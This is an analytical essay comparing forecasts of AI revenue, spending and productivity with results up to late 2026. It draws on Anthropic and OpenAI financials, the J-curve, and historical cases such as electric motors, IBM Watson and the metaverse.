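Many commentators overstate this as proof that AI failed to replace the workers. Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from the 700 it first claimed. Klarna's own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 2,900 in the autumn of 2025, mostly because it did not replace people who left. The 700 figure was never a count of dismissed employees, since outside contractors did much of Klarna's customer service.

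Siemiatkowski's claim that AI could do every job was false when he made it, as his later hiring showed, but his claim that AI could handle most routine customer chats has held up. He had a reason to make the broader claim, because Klarna was preparing to sell shares in New York, which it did in September 2025. Klarna would appear as a reversal in a list of failed AI layoffs, but its fall in headcount would rank among the largest on record for a firm of its size that cited AI.

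## Predictions about AI revenue and spending

Revenue is the easiest outcome of an AI forecast to check, because companies have to record it. American listed companies must also publish results every quarter, have their accounts independently audited every year, and face penalties under securities law for false reports. Several well-known forecasts of AI companies' revenue turned out too low, which is unusual among forecasts of AI's economic effects.

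The figures may still be inaccurate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the third-quarter 2026 results that Anthropic published before listing its shares were unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy. OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks and executives' remarks. Epoch AI, which collects such figures, warns that companies sometimes make false claims about revenue.

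### Run rate and recorded revenue

Most forecasts of AI revenue use annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so its annualised revenue was four times that, or $68 billion. But Anthropic has never earned that much in a year. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, large customers paid Anthropic $26.1 billion in the 12 months to the end of September, 74% of its total revenue. The total was therefore about $35 billion, roughly half the run rate.

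| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's recorded revenue | Multiplied by four | Run rate reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $4.7 billion | $19 billion | More than $27 billion at the end of March |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | $65 billion at the end of July |

The second-quarter figures agree closely. In the first quarter, revenue was growing so fast that the rate at the end of March was far above the three-month average.

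The July figure is harder to interpret. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts July's run rate of $65 billion a year into about $5.4 billion a month. If Anthropic earned that much in July, it averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September, only 7% more. Its run rate had risen by 38% between May and July. Either growth slowed sharply in August, or the $65 billion was based on the last few days of July and revenue for the whole month was lower.

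Companies choose whether to calculate their run rate from a quarter, a month or even a single day of revenue, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services on an ordinary day and $150 million on the day it launches a model. Its run rate is $36.5 billion based on the ordinary day and about $55 billion based on the launch day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

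Companies also count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $70, though each keeps $70. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the sale. In September 2026, news outlets reported OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion, a figure intended to match Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's own method, it was $50 billion.

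### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together at $90 billion annualised by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company at $38 billion annualised in September 2026 | Anthropic at about $65 billion |
| Anthropic's "base case": $2 billion of revenue in 2025 | About $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic: $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
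| OpenAI, in 2025: about $30 billion of revenue in 2026 | On course for about $35 billion |
| Amodei: Anthropic's revenue probably passes OpenAI's by December 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI: $70 billion annualised by the end of 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of November |
| Todd: leading AI companies at $225 billion annualised by the end of 2026 | About $120 billion in the autumn |

Todd's comparison of forecasters includes his own forecasts and those of superforecasters and *AI 2027*. The $100 billion total for OpenAI and Anthropic mixes the two accounting methods, but this hardly affects the conclusion. By the end of September, their combined total was about $118 billion. Anthropic's figure would have to shrink by more than 40% under OpenAI's method to bring that total below the $90 billion that superforecasters forecast.

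Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, gave a revenue figure that was too low. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of it, based the scenario's revenue path on OpenAI growing from $7 billion annualised in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027. A critic argued in *Comments on “AI 2027”* that the scenario's $140 billion for 2027 was implausible because OpenAI itself expected to pass $125 billion only in 2029. The 2027 result is not yet known, but a company's own projection was a poor upper limit on revenue in 2026.

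Historical growth rates were also a poor guide. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* examined OpenAI's 2025 plan, which projected revenue of $13 billion that year, followed by growth of 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. It found no company that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. A forecaster who relied on that base rate would have expected OpenAI to miss its plan, and so far would have been wrong. OpenAI earned roughly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. If its run rate holds at $50 billion to the end of the year, its 2026 revenue will exceed the plan by about $5 billion.

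Anthropic beat its early projections by more. Its run rate had reached $4 billion by July 2025, as Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, compared with a projection of $2 billion in revenue for the whole year. The projection for the second quarter of 2026, mentioned in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, was much easier to get right because two of the three months had passed when the article appeared.

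Amodei told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that Anthropic overtaking OpenAI within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". He was right about recorded revenue, which in the third quarter was $17 billion at Anthropic and about $10 billion at OpenAI. Raising OpenAI's figure by 40%, the gap between its two run rates, gives $14 billion, which is still less than Anthropic's. By September, though, the companies' run rates, $70 billion at OpenAI and $68 billion at Anthropic, were too close to show which company was ahead. Epoch AI had extended each company's growth trend and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. It called this method aggressive because such growth often slows.

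Growth sped up in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents had become good enough for many more customers to pay for, but warns that such a jump can fade, as it did after ChatGPT's launch. Growth has since shown signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises.

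Those expectations fit a path to $70 billion at the end of the year, a target that FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* attributes to Bloomberg. To reach it from $50 billion, OpenAI would need to grow 40% in December. A company can comfortably beat last year's projection and still miss this year's if it has raised its target.

Altman's own forecast can't be judged yet. In November 2025 he said OpenAI's revenue was "well more" than the $13 billion a year that reporters had cited, and hinted that it could reach $100 billion by 2027, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (2025). The first remark was true of the run rate, which had been $13 billion in August, but not necessarily of revenue for the calendar year. The $100 billion figure is ambiguous in the same way, so anyone grading the forecast should decide which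 measure to use before 2027 ends.

### Sales targets and market forecasts

Targets for how many customers will buy an AI product have done worse, and some can't be checked. When Salesforce launched Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, in September 2024, it set a goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025. By the end of October 2025, it had closed about 18,500 deals, more than 9,500 of them paid. Reaching the goal through paid deals alone would have taken an average of about 105,000 agents per deal. Agentforce was then bringing in a little over $500 million a year, which would have been about 50 cents a year per agent if there had been a billion agents.

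Salesforce almost certainly missed its target for the number of Agentforce agents by a very wide margin, but outsiders can't say exactly how wide because the company reports deals and revenue instead of a count of agents. The product was not a failure, since its annual revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, but investors couldn't use a target of that size to predict what Salesforce would earn.

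In December 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had reduced growth targets for a product that helps companies build AI applications, after most salespeople in one American unit missed them. Microsoft denied lowering its overall sales quotas for AI. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the sales quotas are private.

A different problem with market forecasts is that the same firm often makes the forecast and measures the result. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, forecast that the world would spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, up 44%, according to AlgeriaTech's *Two Companies, $44 Billion, and the Future of Enterprise AI*. That implies $1.75 trillion in 2025. In September 2025, Gartner had estimated nearly $1.5 trillion for that year, so its 2025 figure rose by about a sixth within months.

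Gartner's total is also about 13 times the revenue of the whole generative AI market, which the newsletter Exponential View estimates at nearly $200 billion a year. Both figures can be right, because Gartner counts servers, data centres and devices as well as AI services. When Microsoft buys a chip to run a model and a customer then pays to use the model, both payments can count as AI spending. If a start-up quotes $2.52 trillion as the size of its market, most of that figure is therefore other companies' building costs.

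### Commitments as forecasts

A company that signs a long data centre lease is forecasting demand for AI, and it loses money if it is wrong. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing.

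Next year's payments alone slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, before staff costs. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can meet them even if growth stops. Meeting the later payments depends on growth. If the remaining $825 billion falls due evenly over ten years and computing takes half of revenue, Anthropic would need about $165 billion in annual revenue, 2.4 times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that in about seven months at the third quarter's growth rate, or in a little over two years at 10% a quarter. The payment schedule and computing share are invented, but the calculation shows that the commitments are less reckless than comparing $895 billion with one year's revenue suggests, provided growth doesn't stall.

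Underestimating demand is also expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company blamed the loss mainly on about $5 billion of computing power bought on short contracts, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If Anthropic had foreseen the demand and signed long contracts earlier, it would probably have made a profit.

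The quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion is a much less useful measure of the business, because most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $100 that can be exchanged for $100 of shares, and the shares triple in value, the company owes something worth $300 and may have to record a $200 loss, although it has paid nobody. So the loss grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and cites its $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. That is too generous, since Anthropic made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in that half, but it describes the business much more accurately than the net loss does.

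OpenAI is an example of how loosely companies can use the word "commitment". In late 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in computing costs by 2030. The periods differ, so the lower figure was not necessarily a cut. But an announced total can include plans that a company is free to abandon, so a contract in a securities filing is better evidence of a commitment.

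The large technology companies are investing the most in AI. In early 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Epoch AI estimates global AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, about five times what customers pay for generative AI.

That ratio exaggerates the shortfall, because data centres and chips last for years. If they last five years on average, $1 trillion of equipment costs about $200 billion a year to replace. Today's generative AI revenue would roughly cover that annual cost for a single year's purchases, leaving nothing for electricity or staff, and next year's purchases will add to the cost. But companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and the revenue from those doesn't count as generative AI revenue. The spending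 therefore amounts to a forecast that AI revenue will grow several times over within the life of the equipment. It grew that much in each of the past three years.

### What revenue shows about customers

Customers presumably pay for AI because they expect to gain from it, and those who later pay more have had time to find out whether they do. Anthropic's net revenue retention is therefore one of the more persuasive figures in its accounts. It is the amount that customers from a year earlier pay now, divided by what they paid then. Sacra puts it at about 900%, so each $100,000 of spending had grown to about $900,000 on average. More than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over the year.

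Even so, a firm may buy AI because its rivals have, or give its programmers a generous allowance for using it and review the results later. Some customers are start-ups that build Claude into their own products and pay for it with investors' money, which may run out before they become profitable. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a change of plan at a few firms would noticeably affect the total.

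Revenue can also understate the benefit of AI. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers saved that money and got the same service. If competition keeps pushing prices down, that benefit could rise while AI companies' revenue falls.

Strong AI revenue is compatible with the small productivity gains that executives report. The generative AI market is about 0.1% of the world economy, according to You and Bye. If customers gained $2 for every $1 they spent, the total gain would be only about 0.2% of world output.

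Revenue is least informative when a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money renting the provider's computers. The provider records $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has bought anything. If the AI company's valuation then rises, the provider can also record a profit on its stake. Amazon, which supplies and invests in Anthropic, recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion to the value of its stake in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google also supplies and invests in Anthropic, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* flags this overlap as a possible conflict of interest.

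The charge that suppliers' investments paid for Anthropic's growth is weak so far. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so customers have covered nearly all of its costs. The charge is stronger against OpenAI. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion in cash this year, and in February 2026 Nvidia, whose chips it depends on, agreed to invest $30 billion in it. Some of that money will return to Nvidia as sales, and those sales are poor evidence that anyone outside the industry wants more AI.

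## Why use follows announcements slowly

Customers have paid for AI faster than most forecasters expected, but have so far recorded only small financial gains. A similar delay with electric motors and computers lasted decades. The machines worked long before businesses had reorganised around them, and people who had seen them working tended to leave the reorganisation out of their forecasts.

### From demonstration to gain

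Suppose an insurer watches an AI system read 50 claim letters without a mistake. A system with 97% accuracy could pass that test and still misread 60 of the 2,000 letters the insurer receives each day. If nobody knows which 60, clerks have to check all 2,000 and save little time. The insurer can rely on the system when it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, or when it can pick out the letters it is likely to misread.

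To settle an insurance claim, an AI needs access to the customer's policy, earlier claims and the payment software, which may be in systems that different suppliers built in different decades. Engineers have to connect them, and someone has to decide which records the AI may change and who is responsible for errors.

An insurer may gain very little even after it installs AI software. If a claim passes through five departments and spends two days in each, software that does one department's work instantly cuts the wait from ten days to eight. A larger gain requires merging departments, rewriting approval rules and changing people's jobs, which managers may resist if they would lose staff. Employees then have to learn the new routine, including when to overrule the software. The insurer's accounts improve only when it handles more claims with the same staff, or the same number with fewer.

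Reliability, integration, reorganisation and training mostly have to come one after another, because a firm can't sensibly redesign jobs before it knows which tasks it can trust the software with. If each took a year, even a firm that started immediately would not see the gain until four years after the demonstration, and most firms wait to see other firms' results first. Many have barely begun, and most American firms that use AI have made no changes to their business in order to use it.

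### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David published the classic study of such a delay in 1990. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery around 1900, two decades after the invention of the lightbulb. Devine (1983) reports that they supplied about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

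A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this system and used each motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the large gains came when factories gave every machine its own motor. Without the shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one section could stop for changes without shutting down the rest.

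Making good use of electricity usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity also became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, as regional power companies grew. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was above 5%, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

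Electricity was only part of the reason the delay ended. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, and that the two changes reinforced each other. A forecaster studying electric motors could not have foreseen the changes in immigration and wages.

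In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defends the comparison between the spread of electricity and the spread of computers against sceptics who argue that the two have little in common. The comparison seems sound in that the gains depend on rearranging work, but it is a much weaker guide to how long this will take with AI, because an office can change its software without replacing its building.

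### Computers and the productivity J-curve

The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the remark to a New York Times book review from 12 July 1987. American productivity growth sped up after 1995, and in 2000 Solow told the newspaper that computers now showed up in the statistics.

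Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that part of such a delay is a measurement error. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to redesign its processes and train its staff. This work creates know-how, which is valuable but mostly missing from company accounts and national statistics. At first the firm therefore seems to produce less with the same resources. Later the know-how helps it produce more, and its efficiency seems to have grown more than it really has. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

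Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to reorganise the firm around AI and train their colleagues. The firm gives up $2 million of goods and gains know-how worth the same amount. From the third year everybody makes goods again, and the know-how adds $500,000 a year for five years, after which it is out of date.

| Year | Goods produced | Measured output per employee | Corrected for know-how |
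|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 and 2 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 to 7 | $10.5 million | $105,000 | $100,000 |

The last column counts the know-how as output while employees are creating it. In later years it subtracts the $500,000 that the know-how contributes, much as an accountant would subtract the rent on a machine. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by almost 17%, although the firm's underlying efficiency never changes. If output had reached $12 million, the extra $1.5 million would have been a real improvement.

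The same reasoning gives the error in productivity growth for a whole economy:

true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

If firms spend $3 on reorganisation for every $1 of AI equipment, and equipment purchases are 2% of output, then reorganisation spending is 6% of output. If investment grows by 50% a year while the stock of capital grows by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 6% of the 30-point gap, or 1.8 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 20%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.9 points.

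In the 2021 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the know-how behind computer hardware and software would have raised the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. They found that the equivalent effect for AI was small but growing at that time.

One method estimates companies' hidden investment from their share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the method treats part of the difference as know-how. During a bubble it would therefore count investors' excitement as investment, which is a serious weakness when share prices respond even to talk about AI.

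Rice and Guerrini found that AI adopters' revenue per employee dipped and then recovered after ChatGPT's release, which they interpret as a J-curve. But the figures don't show that the same companies dipped and recovered, because the earliest adopters appear only in the first half of the pattern and the latest only in the second.

### Why forecasts about computing have failed

Because of the J-curve, the accounts in the example above would have looked the same for the first two years if the project had failed. Past forecasts about computing have gone wrong because the product didn't do the job, few people wanted it, it spread slowly, or the forecaster was too pessimistic. These cases can look alike at the start.

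#### The product doesn't do the job: Watson

IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. In October 2013, when Watson had earned about $100 million in total, IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, told colleagues she hoped it would bring in $10 billion of revenue. Reports differ on whether she meant total revenue over ten years (ITPro, *IBM creates $1bn Watson business group*) or annual revenue after ten years (IT Business Edge, *Is IBM Watson Struggling?*, 2014). The head of the Watson division expected $1 billion a year by 2018.

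IBM's most ambitious plans for Watson were in cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, according to a University of Texas audit described in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. IBM received about $39 million of this, and the consultancy PwC received most of the rest. As of September 2016, no doctor was using the system to treat patients, according to the audit, quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*.

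IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, found that the system's recommendations came entirely from training by about two dozen doctors at one New York hospital, and that it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer. A Danish hospital decided not to buy it after finding that it agreed with the hospital's doctors in only about a third of cases. Elsewhere, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers, but this showed only that the system could repeat what doctors already did.

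Some doctors in India and Southeast Asia said IBM's Watson cancer software saved them time. But IBM had promised new insights into treatment, and selling the same product to more hospitals would not have produced any. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reports that by 2018 more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners agreed to buy much of IBM's health-data business (Francisco Partners, 2022). The price was more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022).

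#### Few people want it: the metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets and other devices. In Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021*, Mark Zuckerberg hoped that within a decade the metaverse would reach a billion people and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce. He told investors that the company would spend more than $10 billion on its metaverse division, Reality Labs. Blockworks' *Facebook CEO* reported the billion users as a prediction, though Zuckerberg had called the figure a goal.

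A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users and that most visitors did not return after the first month. By mid-2026 Reality Labs had lost a total of nearly $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026).

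These losses overstate the cost of the metaverse, because Reality Labs also develops smart glasses, and Meta has until 2031 to reach its goal. But slow diffusion is a poor explanation for the result so far. About 3.6 billion people use Meta's apps every day, so the company could offer its virtual world to nearly half of humanity at almost no cost. The technology worked well enough for people to try it, but most of them left.

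#### It works but spreads slowly: office computers

In a June 1975 Business Week article on the office of the future, Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that businesses' use of paper for records and letters would be falling by 1980. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described the desk he expected to have in 1995, with a screen and keyboard for calling up documents and messages.

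Pake was about right. Giuliano was right that paper use would fall, but in American offices it kept rising until about 2000, partly because computers and cheap printers made printing so easy. The decline began after 25 years instead of five, a slippage ratio of 5. Businesses spent heavily on computers throughout that period, and concluding in 1985 that the machines had failed would have been a mistake.

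#### The forecaster is too pessimistic: quantum computers

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers impractically long. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "very useful" quantum computers would be early if they arrived in 15 years and late if they took 30, and that many people would believe an estimate of 20. Shares in the quantum companies IonQ and Rigetti fell by roughly 40% the next day. In March he invited quantum executives to an Nvidia event to explain why he was wrong, and in June he said the field was reaching an "inflection point". That September Nvidia's venture arm invested in three quantum companies, so by then Nvidia had a financial interest in optimism about the field.

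Huang's first forecast runs until at least 2040, so nobody can yet say that he was too pessimistic. His statements are also consistent, because a machine could help chemists with a few problems years before most people would call it very useful.

Evidence on the pace of progress in quantum computing is mixed. Brooks notes that quantum computers had factored a 4-bit number by 2001 and a 35-bit number by late 2024, while the smallest numbers that protect commercial data have 1,024 bits. He estimates that closing the gap at that rate would take another 500 years, though his figures imply more than 700. That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because the main obstacle is error correction, and a breakthrough there would speed up everything else. Between 2019 and 2025, better algorithms alone cut Google researchers' estimate of the quantum bits needed to break 2,048-bit encryption from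 20 million to under one million.

One forecast in AI has already proved too pessimistic. Surveyed researchers' median forecast for a solution to a problem like Navier–Stokes was about 2054, nearly three decades too late.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Many executives explain disappointment with a new technology by citing the hype cycle, a curve Gartner has published since 1995. On the curve, expectations rise after an "innovation trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and settle on a "plateau of productivity" when mainstream adoption takes off. Every year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

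Gartner's hype cycle is hard to test because the curve's vertical axis has no units. In 2010 the researchers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer compared Gartner's placements with other data and found that many technologies did not follow the curve. The investor Michael Mullany later reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the stages roughly as the curve implies. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Others spread widely without falling out of favour, and about six in ten of those that did fall out of favour never recovered.

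These estimates depend on judgements about when a technology is in the trough, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the curve is clearly a poor forecast for any one technology. An executive who says a product is "just in the trough" implies that it will recover, but by The Economist's figures it probably won't.

The trough isn't a reliable sign of trouble either. Gartner placed generative AI there in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone took in more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. The curve describes expectations, and customers can spend more on a technology while expecting less of it.

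### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasts fail because people jump between processes that run at very different speeds. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, after which major improvements may arrive every six months or so. Hype grows much faster. Brooks writes that no San Francisco bus advertised AI agents in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement on the buses was about them. Putting software to use at scale typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware takes longer. A technology must be in continuous use for over 50 years to reshape the world's economy.

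This explains well why a forecaster who has watched models improve every six months might expect offices to change at the same pace. The numbers are much less reliable, because Brooks supports them with only a few examples and the choice of dates affects the result. He follows the Unix operating system from 1969 to 2012, when Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux, but many companies were running Linux on their servers a decade earlier. Smartphones are hardware, and more than half of American adults had one by 2013, six years after the first iPhone. In his January scorecard, Brooks also admits that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in its first eight years to a total of 582 after another eight.

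The starting date matters even more for the 50-year figure. American manufacturing sped up about 35 years after the first electric motor in a factory. The productivity growth that Solow eventually noticed began about 44 years after the first commercial computers, but 14 years after IBM's first personal computer. A 35-year lag for AI would end in 2047 if counted from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and in 2057 if counted from ChatGPT.

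A reader asked in the comments whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years with generative AI instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology in his essay. His warning about wishful thinking is fair, but it doesn't answer the question, which has to be settled with evidence.

### Whether generative AI is spreading faster

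There is good evidence that Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that almost 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. By August 2025 the share was about 55%. Three years after the first mass-market personal computer, about 20% of people used one, and the internet had reached about 30% at the same stage.

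Generative AI's rapid adoption shows that software can reach a large share of the public in less than 20 years. But people could try ChatGPT for free on devices they already owned, whereas a personal computer in the early 1980s cost well over a thousand dollars. Generative AI was therefore adopted quickly in part because companies and governments had spent decades spreading computers and the internet.

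In 1984 about a quarter of American workers used a computer in their jobs, and in 2024 about 28% used generative AI, so Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded that generative AI was entering workplaces about as quickly as the personal computer had. American productivity growth picked up about 11 years after 1984. The same interval after 2024 would end in 2035, after the deadlines of most of the executive forecasts discussed here.

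The interval could well be shorter this time because AI can help with its own adoption. A coding agent can connect old databases, write training material and test a new process, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The rapid rise in researchers' use of agents at OpenAI in 2026 shows how quickly people can change their habits when a product is good enough and their firm has unlimited access, expert staff and no outside customers to protect. Ordinary firms will probably take longer, because an agent can't decide who is liable for a wrong insurance payment or persuade a manager to give up a department.

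### Telling a slow success from a failure

Companies can defend almost any failed forecast by saying the benefits will come later. Meta could argue that the metaverse is in the dip of its J-curve, and any company could say the same of an AI project that has produced nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly argue that optimism about a technology can be reasonable despite disappointing productivity figures, but the figures would also be disappointing if the optimism were wrong. People who compare AI with electricity and computers are also choosing technologies that succeeded. Brooks mentions the Hyperloop, a plan for passenger capsules in near-vacuum tubes. Hyperloop One, one of the companies founded to build it, closed in 2023.

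Slow successes and failures should differ in ways that outsiders can observe before the productivity figures settle the matter.

| What to check | A slow success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the actual job, in independent tests | Improve from year to year | Stall, or nobody publishes any |
| People who tried it a year ago | Use it more and for harder tasks | Have mostly stopped |
| Firms that reorganised early | Pull ahead of similar firms | Look the same as the others |
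| When spending on the changeover slows | Measured productivity rises | Measured productivity only returns to its old level |

Watson for Oncology had failed the first check by 2017, since no independent study had tested whether it improved care. Horizon Worlds had failed the second by 2022. Office computers passed both in the 1980s, long before productivity statistics improved.

Generative AI passes the first check clearly in programming and mathematics, and less clearly in ordinary office work, where there are fewer independent tests. It also passes the second, because Anthropic's large customers spend far more than they did a year ago. The third is still open, because Rice and Guerrini's estimate is in the right direction but the true value could be close to zero. Nobody can apply the fourth yet, because companies are still increasing their spending.

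The third check could be a proper forecast if its supporters set a deadline now. For example, they could predict that firms that had reorganised around AI by the end of 2024 will be measurably more productive than similar firms by the end of 2029, and not simply because they cut more staff. Five years is far less than electric motors needed but longer than the three that executives have given themselves. Rice and Guerrini intend to keep extending their data, so they could follow the same adopters and see whether the firms that dipped are the ones that recover. If the reorganised firms are still no more productive by the deadline, supporters could reasonably ask for more time only if they could say what took longer than expected.
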